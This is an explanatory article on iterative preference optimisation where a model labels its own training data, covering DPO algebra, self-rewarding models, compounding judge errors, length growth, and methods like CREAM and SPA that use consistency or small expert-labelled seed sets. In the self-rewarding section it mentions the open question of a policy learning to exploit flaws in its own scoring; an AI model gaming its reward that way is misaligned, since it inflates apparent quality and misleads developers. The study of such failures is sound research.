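# Correcting model-judged preference data with a small set of expert labels in iterative preference optimisation

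## How preference optimisation works when a model labels its own data

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A labeller picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. Developers apply it after pretraining the model on a large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. An advantage of comparisons over examples is that people can often judge an answer more easily than they can write one.

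People originally labelled preference data, but models now often do it. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a strong model picks the preferred and rejected answers in most of the popular datasets for this kind of training. A developer can also let the model in training write the answers, choose between them and learn from its own choices, then repeat the process with the updated model. This saves most of the cost of human labelling, but every mistaken choice becomes training data, and the mistakes can grow from round to round. A small set of expert labels can counter some of these mistakes. How the training works determines where developers can use those labels.

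### From a preference pair to a loss

A preference pair is a prompt x with two answers and a label for which answer is better. The winner is written y_w and the loser y_l. The model being trained is called the policy, written π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it produces answer y to prompt x.

To learn from comparisons one needs an assumption about how labellers choose. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score, its reward r, and makes the probability of winning depend on the difference between two rewards:

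$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

σ is the logistic function, so two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. A labeller who follows Bradley–Terry exactly will therefore pick the lower-reward answer 27 times in 100 when the difference is 1, so one odd label does not prove that the labeller is bad. Bradley–Terry gives each answer a single number, so it cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves, for a three-answer case of this kind, that repeated rounds of training can cycle without settling.

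The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to the labels and then trains the policy to earn high reward. Left unchecked, the policy would wander off to strange answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref, a fixed copy of the model, normally the one from which training starts:

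$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence here is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree. The constant β scales the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a small β allows a large move.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the best policy takes the reference probability of each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and divides by a normalising term Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

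$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\Big]$$

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can do. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference. What remains is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio of policy to reference policy. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula and asking for the policy under which the observed labels are most probable yields the DPO loss (DPO for direct preference optimisation):

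$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity inside σ is the margin, the implicit reward of the winner minus that of the loser.

Take one pair, with answer A labelled better than answer B, and set β to 0.1, a common choice. The probability of a whole answer is a product over all its words and therefore tiny, so one works with logarithms. Suppose that after some training the numbers stand like this:

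| | Log-probability, reference policy | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (winner) | −60 | −56 | +4 | +0.4 |
| B (loser) | −58 | −64 | −6 | −0.6 |

Before the first step, the policy and reference were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was −log 0.5, or 0.69. Now the margin is 1.0, σ(1.0) is 0.73, and the loss has fallen to −log 0.73, or 0.31. The pair's effect on the policy update is proportional to σ(−margin), which has dropped from 0.50 to 0.27.

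Suppose the label were reversed. With the same policy, the margin would be −1.0, the loss 1.31 and the push 0.73, nearly three times as strong. DPO pushes hardest on pairs whose labels contradict the policy's current ordering. This is desirable if the label is right, but if it is wrong, this is the worst place to push, and nothing in the loss distinguishes the two cases.

The loss also depends only on the difference. If A had fallen from −60 to −62 and B from −58 to −70, the margin would again be 1.0 and the loss the same. Lambert reports that, in practice, both answers commonly become less probable, with the loser falling further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers absent from the training data, though the practical effect of this shift is not well understood. Lambert also reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO in several comparisons.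 DPO is still widely used because it is simple and lets developers try out new data quickly.

### One round, and the next

Plain DPO uses a dataset collected once, while iterative DPO makes a new dataset with each version of the model. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the procedure as an algorithm, and most published versions follow the same order of steps.

1. Collect prompts. They may come from real users or an existing dataset, or a model may write new ones in the style of a few examples.
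2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Have a judge, meaning whatever model supplies the labels, score or rank the answers. The best and the worst become a preference pair with a model label.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
5. Put the trained model in the place of the old one and start again.

Sampling fresh answers from the model being trained can matter more than changing who rates them. Shen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had rated answers from many different models. They measured the length-controlled win rate, which is the share of comparisons won against a baseline model, adjusted for answer length. Replacing GPT-4's ratings with those of a small reward model raised the win rate only from 20.4% to 20.8%, while replacing the answers with the Mistral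 model's own raised it to 23.7%. They also found that, for the same total number of pairs, more rounds with fewer pairs each reached a higher peak than fewer, larger rounds.

When the model trained on its own answers, their average length rose from about 1,600 to about 2,200 characters, an unwanted side effect that worsened with further rounds. Two answers from the same model also tend to be similar, which makes it harder for the judge to choose between them.

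In step 5, the developer can keep the original model as the reference policy throughout, or replace the reference each round along with the policy. The penalty measures the policy's distance from the original model if the reference is fixed, but only the distance covered in the current round if the reference is replaced, so it starts again from zero in the next round.

In the algebra above, if the judge's rewards stay the same and every round reaches its optimum, each round multiplies the reference model's probability of an answer by exp(r/β), apart from normalisation. Three rounds with β = 0.1 therefore end at the same model as one round with β ≈ 0.033 if the reference is replaced after each round. If the reference is fixed, the target stays the same however many rounds are run. Real training stops short of the optimum, and a judge that is itself being trained changes over the rounds, so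 this is only a guide to the direction of the effect.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) tested both options on mathematics problems. Replacing the reference produced a much better final model, and the paper gives the same explanation, that training then in effect maximises the reward with no penalty. The generated solutions also quickly became less varied, and by the third round, sampling from the current policy alone no longer improved test accuracy. How far this advantage carries over depends on the reward, because maximising it without a penalty is reasonable when it is correct, but a judge's labels are sometimes wrong.

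When some labels are wrong, further rounds can lower quality. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, replacing the reference policy each round. A reward model judged the responses, and they flipped a tenth of its labels at random. Quality peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They point out that a reference policy trained on wrong labels becomes part of the next round's loss, so the error persists even if the new labels are correct.

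In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as superstitious optimism in small models, then ran rounds of DPO that always treated the newest model's answers as preferred and the initial model's as rejected. When each round continued from the last model, the trait often strengthened, in some runs to an extreme. When each round restarted from the initial model, it mostly did not. Restarting changed both the starting weights and the reference policy, so their effects can't be separated, and no judge was involved. Still, the results suggest that much of the danger comes from carrying the model forward, and less from reusing its text.

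*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes an intermediate method, TR-DPO, which updates the reference model either by gradually blending in the current policy or by replacing it with that policy at set intervals.

### Three kinds of judge

The easiest judge to set up is a language model with a grading prompt. The judge may be the policy itself, and the prompt may ask for a score for each answer or a choice between two. The prompt's wording can greatly affect how often the judge agrees with human rankings. Yuan, Pang and colleagues, whose system the next part describes, tried two scoring prompts on the same model. One awarded points one at a time for qualities such as relevance and coverage, and agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The other offered five ready-made descriptions to choose from, and agreed on 26.6%. For direct comparisons, *Self-Consistency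 of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt that instructs the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Each of these can cause systematic bias, meaning label mistakes that favour one kind of answer, and the instruction does not guarantee that the judge will avoid it.

A separate reward model is a network trained on earlier preference pairs, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption, to return a score or a ranking directly. Shen and colleagues used one called PairRM and found that it was more effective than a prompted judge and needed less compute, since it generates no text. Such a model normally stays frozen through all the rounds, so its mistakes do not compound. But the policy keeps changing, and its later answers may look less and less like the ones the reward model was trained on.

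The implicit reward can serve as a judge without further training, because after one round of DPO the developer already has the models from before and after that round. *Dr. SoW* (2024) computes the log-ratio of the later model's probability to the earlier model's for each of two answers, and labels the answer with the higher value as preferred. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses labels of this sort for further rounds of training. The developer has to keep the earlier model, because comparing a model with an identical reference gives every answer an implicit reward of zero. Since the implicit reward reflects only what the model learned in the previous round, that round's label errors carry over into the new labels.

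*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, simplifies further by using an answer's log-probability under the current policy as its reward, so the reward contains no outside information. Training on this reward raises the probability of answers that were already likely, which helps to the extent that those answers are correct.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

The best-known early example of a model labelling its own data is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that a frozen reward model limits how far the policy can improve, and proposes using one model as both the policy and the judge so that the judge can improve too.

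The researchers began with Llama 2 70B and human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which contributors wrote and ranked answers. From it they took 3,200 highly ranked prompts and answers as examples to imitate. They also built 1,630 examples of judging. People had not written any judgements, so a fine-tuned version of the model produced them, each with a short justification and a score out of five. The researchers used the human rankings only to filter these judgements, keeping those whose scores put the answers in the same order. The contributors were not vetted specialists, and at most stand in for experts.

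The first model, M1, was fine-tuned on both sets. A fixed chat model supplied new prompts, and M1 wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair, and ties were discarded. Training M1 with DPO on 3,964 of these pairs produced M2. M2 then labelled 6,942 pairs, and training on those produced M3.

The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% for M1 to 15.4% for M2 and 20.4% for M3. These win rates are not corrected for length, and the average answer length also rose, from 1,092 for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. A blind human evaluation agreed with GPT-4 on the direction of change, but it covered only 50 prompts and the annotators were the paper's authors. Gains were smaller on mathematics and reasoning than elsewhere, and scores on several standard benchmarks fell slightly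 between M1 and M3.

When each model acted as judge, its agreement with held-out human rankings was 65.1% for a model trained only on the examples to imitate, 78.7% for M1, 80.4% for M2 and 81.7% for M3. Most of the improvement came from judging examples filtered with a modest amount of human ranking data, which added 13.6 points, while two rounds of self-training added 3.0. When Yuan and colleagues left the judging examples out, the scores bunched at 4 out of 5, so few usable pairs remained (541, then 429), and the resulting models performed much worse.

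The agreement figures also come from tests on answers that people had written. In the loop, the judge had to label the policy's answers, which grew longer each round, and the test did not measure its accuracy on those. Later work did not reproduce the steady rise in agreement. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran a self-rewarding baseline with a length control for four rounds and measured agreement with human labels from Open Assistant. By one of its two counts, agreement over the four rounds was 63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5%. The paper's own method, which also trains the model on evaluations of its judgements, peaked in the second round as well.

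Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary because they had run only three iterations in a single setting, and they expected the improvement to level off in realistic use. They noted that responses had grown longer and that length is known to correlate with estimated quality. They left open whether the policy could learn to exploit flaws in its own scoring, and they had not evaluated safety. They also said that using one language model for the training reward and another for the final evaluation needed closer analysis than they had given it.

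### Where expert labels can enter

The model can train on a seed set of expert-labelled preference pairs before the first round of self-labelling. The human rankings used to train M1 served much the same purpose, but they were formatted as judging examples rather than as preference pairs.

Developers can also use a sample of expert labels to estimate how often the judge is wrong, then change the DPO loss to compensate for that error rate. One such loss, rDPO, uses the rate at which labels are flipped, and Fu and Xue note that its guarantees hold for random errors.

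Another option is to correct the judge before training the policy on its labels. This requires a calibration set of pairs labelled by both an expert and the model, which can be used to estimate where the judge is wrong and adjust its scores.

An expert who can label only a few hundred pairs should perhaps not choose them at random. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the gap between two implicit rewards to measure how hard a pair is, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the selection of comparisons as a problem in its own right. A judge's margins take almost no extra work to obtain for every pair in a round, so they are an obvious first guide to which pairs the expert should label, provided the judge is not confidently wrong.

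## How labelling errors grow from round to round

Random labelling errors favour no kind of answer, so they mostly cancel out, and a judge that makes many of them can still move the policy in the right direction. Systematic bias does not cancel out. A biased judge can move the policy in the wrong direction even if it mislabels few pairs, and each round of training can add to the effect of the round before.

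### Random error weakens a preference, bias can reverse it

Suppose experts prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a judge copies their labels but flips a fraction e of them at random. The share of model labels that favour A is then

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). As long as e is below one half, p′ stays on the same side of one half as p. With p = 0.9, A still wins 58% of the labels even if the judge flips 40% of them (e = 0.4). The reward difference that Bradley–Terry training fits to those labels shrinks from 2.20 to 0.32, so the policy still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

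More labels can make up for the loss. Telling 58% from a coin toss as reliably as 90% takes about 68 times as many labels, which is affordable only because model labels are cheap. When there are few pairs, the random flips do not average out, and DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the policy's ordering. Random error can therefore still do damage. It may have done so in Fu and Xue's run, where a tenth of the labels were wrong at random and quality fell in the third round.

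Now let the mistakes favour A. The judge picks A in a fraction a of the cases where experts prefer B, and picks B in a smaller fraction b of the cases where experts prefer A:

$$p' = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

With p = 0.45, a = 0.27 and b = 0, this gives p′ = 0.60. Experts slightly prefer B, but the model labels clearly favour A. This judge contradicts the experts on only 15% of the pairs, compared with 40% for the random judge above, but collecting more of its labels makes the wrong preference more certain. The disagreement rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the effect of training on the labels.

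### An illustrative example: padded answers

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy pads 30% of its answers with needless text. When a pair contains one padded and one plain answer, experts prefer the padded one 45% of the time and the judge prefers it 60% of the time, as in the calculation above. If pairs form at random, 42% of them contain one of each. A judge that made no other mistakes would look excellent, because it would disagree with the experts on only about 6% of all pairs.

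Under Bradley–Terry, a 60% preference for padded answers corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The optimal policy weights each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, so one round of training adds 0.405/β to the log-odds of padding, which are the logarithm of the ratio of padded to plain answers. This example sets β to 1 and assumes that every round reaches its optimum and that only padding affects the reward. The log-odds start at −0.847 and rise by 0.405 each round if the developer replaces the reference policy every round. Expert labels would instead lower them by 0.201 a round.

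| Labels and reference policy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels, reference replaced | 30% | 26% | 22% | 19% |
| Unchanged judge, reference replaced | 30% | 39% | 49% | 59% |
| Unchanged judge, reference fixed | 30% | 39% | 39% | 39% |

Padding keeps growing because each round starts from the policy the previous round produced and applies the same bias towards padding again, even though the judge is no worse in the third round than in the first. With a fixed reference policy, the optimum is the same in every round, so padding stops growing at 39%.

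That protection depends on β. At the more common value of 0.1, the same reward difference multiplies the odds of padding by about 58 in a single round, and the share of padded responses rises to 96% with either kind of reference policy. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but a fixed reference only limits the drift, and that limit may be high.

Adding a few expert labels to the preference data would not help much here. If experts labelled a share w of the mixed pairs, the padded answer would win 60% − 15% × w of those pairs, which falls below half only when w exceeds two thirds. A small expert-labelled set has to be used in another way, for example to estimate the size of the bias so that the developer can correct the remaining labels.

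### When the judge changes with the policy

So far the judge has stayed the same in every round. If the policy judges its own answers, or if the judge is the implicit reward from the last round, training on padded winning answers can also make the judge score padding higher.

Suppose that the judge's reward for padding rises by half as much as the policy's log-odds of padding have risen since the start. With a fixed reference policy, padding goes to 39%, 44% and 47% in successive rounds and levels off at 49%. If the judge's reward rises by the full amount, the fixed reference no longer stops the growth. Padding goes to 39%, 49% and 59%, as it did with an unchanged judge and a replaced reference, and keeps rising. Replacing the reference as well makes the growth accelerate. Even if the judge's reward rises by only half as much as the log-odds, padding then goes to 39%, 54% and 75%.

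By the same arithmetic, the drift would slow if the judge's bias towards padding weakened as padding became common, or if expert labels improved the judge between rounds.

### Length growth with a fixed judge

Length is the easiest of these biases to observe because it can be measured by counting characters. Shen and colleagues used a frozen reward model, PairRM, and replaced the reference policy each round, as in the second row of the table. The judge alone cannot explain the length growth they found. Two single-round runs both used PairRM as the judge and differed only in the source of the answers. Average length was more than a third higher with the policy's own answers than with other models' answers. Replacing GPT-4's ratings with PairRM's while keeping the other models' answers had hardly changed the length.

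Much of the apparent improvement came with the extra length. Between these two runs, the plain win rate, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, rose 8.8 points, from 16.4% to 25.2%, while the length-controlled win rate rose only 2.9 points. A developer who looked only at the plain win rate would have overestimated the progress roughly threefold.

Shen and colleagues suspect that the DPO loss works poorly on pairs of near-identical answers. Measured with sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, the similarity between the two answers in a pair was 0.86 when both came from the policy and 0.64 when they came from other models. The policy also gave its own winning and losing answers almost the same probability, with an average log-probability per token of −0.268 for winners and −0.271 for losers. The loss still trains the policy to separate the two answers.

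One proposed remedy changes the loss so that a pair counts for more when the reference policy already gave the judge's winner a higher probability than the loser, and for less when it did not. In later rounds this produced much shorter answers at similar benchmark scores. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so the change also acts partly as a length penalty. Length problems also depended on the base model. They were severe in two versions of Mistral 7B, while stronger models generally had fewer.

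The growth in length therefore combines the effects of at least the judge, the loss and the starting model. Experts did not rate the longer answers, so it is unclear how much of the extra text they would have found useless. The experiment does show that freezing the judge is not enough to keep the policy's behaviour stable.

### Errors measured against known answers

Measuring the judge's errors directly requires the right label for everything the policy produces. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems whose known answers stand in for expert labels. They trained the policy with reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. The policy writes a group of G solutions to a problem, each solution gets a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

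They define two rates that bear on the growth of errors:

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^{\star}|, \qquad \rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

Here r is the reward used in training, r* is the correct reward (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), and r̃ is the reward that the policy would assign from its own answers alone. The first quantity, the reward noise rate, is the average size of the error in r. The second, the self-feedback bias rate, is 1 when r always equals r̃.

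Majority voting rewards every solution that reaches the group's most common answer, so its self-feedback bias rate is 1 by construction. If the majority is right, the noise rate is zero. But if 10 of 16 solutions agree on a wrong answer, 4 are right and 2 give other wrong answers, then the 10 are wrongly rewarded and the 4 are wrongly denied a reward, which makes the noise rate 14/16, or 0.875. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, so it gets a larger share of the vote in the next round.

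Tan and colleagues observed this pattern in training. In the self-rewarded runs, noise accumulated, and the errors shifted towards rewarding wrong answers. When the policy graded its solutions through a prompt instead of a vote, its rewards followed its own confidence less closely overall, but they could still follow it closely on wrong solutions. The final accuracies show the cost:

| Source of reward | Mathematics, average accuracy | Mathematics, at least 1 of 8 right | Arithmetic, average accuracy | Arithmetic, at least 1 of 16 right |
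|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| Known answers | 38.9% | 55.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Policy as prompted judge | 13.4% | 22.5% | 48.3% | 70.6% |

The mathematics columns come from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six competition-style benchmarks, and the arithmetic columns from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. On the mathematics benchmarks, training with the prompted judge roughly halved the model's accuracy. But self-judging lowered accuracy in only two of the five combinations of model and dataset tested, and raised it in the other three. In the arithmetic runs, self-judging never came close to the accuracy reached by training on known answers.

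In a controlled experiment, Tan and colleagues started from the correct rewards on the arithmetic problems and added errors of a chosen kind and amount. Errors that followed the policy's predictions did substantially more harm than the same amount of independent error. Rewarding wrong answers also did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Both results fit the distinction between random error and bias in the padding example.

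They then ran the reverse experiment, correcting some of the majority-vote rewards during training. Without corrections, final accuracy was 57.6%. Correcting a randomly chosen 10% of the undeserved rewards raised it to 66.6%, correcting 30% to 75.4%, and correcting half to 83.1%. Correcting every missing reward but none of the undeserved ones gave 74.8%.

This result is encouraging for anyone with few expert labels, because correcting a tenth of one kind of mistake gained nine points. But a tenth of the mistakes in a whole training run is still a lot, and the researchers could find them only because they knew every answer. An expert would have to look through many correct labels to find the mistakes. The tasks also have a single right answer, unlike most requests for which developers use preference pairs.

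### Agreement between successive models

Without known answers or expert labels, researchers can at least check the judge's consistency. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compared each round's judge with the previous round's. They used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 3,400 human-written examples, with the implicit reward as the judge, and measured accuracy on five question-answering and mathematics datasets.

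In Wang and colleagues' account, errors start to grow when two answers are nearly equal in quality. The judge still has to pick a winner, and the training treats the pick as certain. For example, an implicit reward difference of 0.405 means a 60% preference under Bradley–Terry, but a judge that always labels the higher-scoring answer as the winner turns it into 100%. Wang and colleagues call the result rewarding bias. It may begin as a nearly random choice between two good answers, but once the model has trained on that choice, its implicit reward favours the same kind of answer in the next round.

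CREAM has the current and the previous judge each rank five answers to every prompt. The consistency rate C is the share of answer pairs that both judges put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The training loss then mixes the label with its opposite:

$$\mathcal{L} = C \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

Ordinary DPO widens a pair's margin for as long as training lasts. With this loss, the gradient on a pair is proportional to C − σ(margin), so it vanishes once σ(margin), the policy's preference for the winner, reaches C. Wang and colleagues say the aim is to learn less from pairs that successive models rank differently. But the algorithm uses a single average C for the whole round, so it softens every label equally, including those on which the two models agreed.

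The effect on Llama 3 was large in later rounds. M1 is the fine-tuned model before any preference training:

| Average accuracy | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

Plain self-rewarding lost more than 12 points between M2 and M6, and the loss accelerated. A developer who stopped after two rounds of preference training would have seen almost no sign of it. CREAM peaked at M4 and then declined slightly.

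On the weaker Llama 2, plain self-rewarding fell from 49.35 to 40.08 by M3, while CREAM rose only slightly, to 50.51. An outside reward model, helped by the datasets' known answers, reached 59.35. For this model, consistency prevented most of the damage but brought little of the improvement that better labels could bring. On Llama 3, CREAM finished slightly ahead of the outside reward model at M3.

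Consistency is also weak evidence that the labels are right. After CREAM's training, the judges behind M2 and M3 ordered 92% of answer pairs the same way, while ranking accuracy on pairs with known labels was at most 70%. These figures come from different sets of pairs, but suppose for illustration that they held on the same set, with each judge wrong on 30% of pairs. Exactly one judge is wrong on the 8% where they disagree, so both are wrong on (30% + 30% − 8%)/2, or 26%, of all pairs. Comparing the judges would therefore miss most of their mistakes.

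Successive models should be expected to share errors, because each is trained from the one before. In the padding example, a judge that favours padded answers in one round will probably favour them in the next, so the two judges agree and the consistency rate C stays high. Training strengthens this agreement, because the current model learned from the previous judge's labels. With a higher C, the loss can push the policy further towards the preferences the two judges share. Comparing successive models can catch labels that change arbitrarily from round to round, and CREAM's benefit seems to come from this.

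Comparing models that differ more can expose more labelling errors. Tan and colleagues trained two copies of the policy on different halves of the problems and pooled their answers to set the rewards. They also made other changes to the training. Their method scored 37.5% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 33.0% when one model's majority vote set the rewards and 38.9% when known answers did. But both copies started from the same model, so they could share any mistake it had already learned. When Wang and colleagues compared the Llama 2 judge with the outside reward model rather than its own predecessor, average accuracy after one round was about 50.2 instead of 48.8, although the same change did not help Llama 3.

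### What the convergence theorem guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* makes a theoretical case that self-rewarding corrects itself. It proves that repeated rounds make a model stable even if it starts out unsure of its answers, and presents this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The analysis uses the model's own log-probability of an answer as the reward and the previous round's model as the reference policy.

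Write y*_T(x) for the answer to prompt x that the model finds most likely after T rounds, and n for the number of pairs per round. Let F be the share of prompts on which the model gives this favourite answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. The theorem puts an upper limit on F:

$$F \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

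The sign ≲ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and the bound holds with high probability over the training data. κ₀ measures the initial model's uncertainty as the average of one over the probability of its most likely answer. The constant c is the lowest probability of any most likely answer in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely.

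The proof assumes that c and γ are above zero, that the class of models contains the optimum of the training objective, and that β is at most of order 1/√n. The second term in the brackets reflects the initial model's influence and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. A companion result shows that one round may not be enough, because for some problems any single-round method leaves the model with low confidence in its most likely answer on a share of prompts of at least order √(κ₀/n).

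A poor starting model keeps its influence through c, which is a difficulty for the claim that the starting point stops mattering. The minimum that defines c includes the initial model, so κ₀ can never exceed 1/c. The second term is therefore no larger than the first from the beginning, and extra rounds can improve the whole bound by at most a factor of two.

More importantly for expert labels, the bound includes no expert preference. Its favourite answer, y*, is the one to which the model itself assigns the highest probability. The paper acknowledges that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference.

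One can test whether convergence implies agreement with experts by working out the update. With the log-probability as the reward, multiplying the old probability by exp(r/β) gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the gaps between them and never changes their order. Suppose a prompt has one padded and one plain answer, and β is 1 again. If the padded answer starts at 60%, it rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, and if it starts at 30%, it falls to 16%, 3% and 0.1%. Both runs converge in the sense of the theorem, and the result would be the same whichever answer experts preferred. With limited data, sampling error could occasionally swap two close answers, but nothing makes those swaps favour the experts' choice. Convergence on this reward therefore does not imply agreement with experts.

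Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, reach a matching result for a related reward, the probability that another sample from the model gives the same answer. They analyse training on a single problem with n possible answers and add a term that pulls the model towards giving all answers equal probability. If the term's weight is below 1/n, almost every run settles on the answer that was most likely at the start. A larger weight can keep the correct answer among the samples, but it cannot correct a wrong majority because the term treats all answers alike.

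Self-rewarding can still raise accuracy if the model's most common answer is right more often than one of its answers drawn at random. The arithmetic results above fit this explanation well. Majority voting raised average accuracy from 41.5% to 57.4%, while the share of problems with at least one right answer among 16 fell from 89.2% to 60.2%. The two final figures are nearly equal because the model by then gave almost the same answer every time. It had improved on problems where its most common answer was right and stopped producing the correct answer on many others.

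The theorem also does not cover Yuan and colleagues' system, whose judge graded answers through a prompt and had trained on examples filtered with human rankings. This training gave the system outside information before its first round of self-labelling. In the log-probability model, such information would matter a great deal at that point, because whichever answer starts ahead eventually wins.

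## Starting from a small expert-labelled seed set

Expert labels can have an outsized effect when they are used before the first round, because every later judge is derived from the model that starts that round. If a policy trained on a seed set of a few hundred or a few thousand pairs generalises well, the experts' preferences carry over to answers they never saw. But the seed set gives little guidance on kinds of answers it does not contain, and the policy keeps producing new kinds as it trains.

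### Spread Preference Annotation

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) built *Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA) around this idea. It starts from a supervised fine-tuned model, π_init, and has four steps.

1. Train π_init with DPO on the seed set to obtain π₀.
2. Sample two answers from the latest model to each of a batch of new prompts.
3. Compute each answer's implicit reward with π_init as the reference, and label the answer with the higher reward as the winner.
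4. Train the latest model on these pairs with a slightly changed DPO loss, then return to step 2 with fresh prompts.

Training in step 4 uses the latest model as the reference policy, so that reference changes every round. The judge in step 3 always measures from π_init. The log-ratio behind its score in round t therefore adds up everything the model has learned since supervised fine-tuning:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)} + \sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\log\frac{\pi_s(y\mid x)}{\pi_{s-1}(y\mid x)}$$

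The first term on the right is the change from training on the seed, and the sum contains the changes from training on the model's own labels. The seed therefore contributes directly to the labels in every round, although SPA trains on it only once. If the judge used the previous round's model as its reference instead, only the last term of the sum would remain, and from the second round on the seed would affect new labels only through the labels it had already influenced.

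Kim and colleagues compared these options by training the same first-round model for one more round with different judges. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts and also uses a version of GPT-4 as the evaluator.

| Judge in the second round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this round | 10.57% | 11.89% |
| Implicit reward, measured from π_init | 15.08% | 19.56% |
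| Implicit reward, measured from the previous model | 13.73% | 17.66% |
| PairRM, a frozen reward model | 13.57% | 13.72% |
| Probability under the current model, no reference | 12.83% | 12.35% |

The order of the results fits the argument for keeping the seed's term. But each row is a single run, and the two kinds of implicit reward differ by only 1.35 points. Repeating SPA with different random seed sets changed the length-controlled win rate by more than that.

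In step 4, SPA changes the loss to address wrong labels. It softens the labels of the tenth of pairs on which the policy in training is least confident in the label. The loss on these pairs has the same form as CREAM's, with a fixed 0.9 in place of the consistency rate C. The softening is mild. If the policy gives both possible labels of a pair equal probability, the push falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

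The policy in training starts as a copy of the judge, so it tends to be confident in the judge's mistakes. To loosen this link, SPA measures confidence with an imagined model that has moved further from the reference policy than the real one. It computes this model's logits, the raw scores that determine the probabilities of the next token, by extrapolation:

$$\tilde h = (1+\lambda)\,h_{\theta} - \lambda\,h_{\text{ref}}$$

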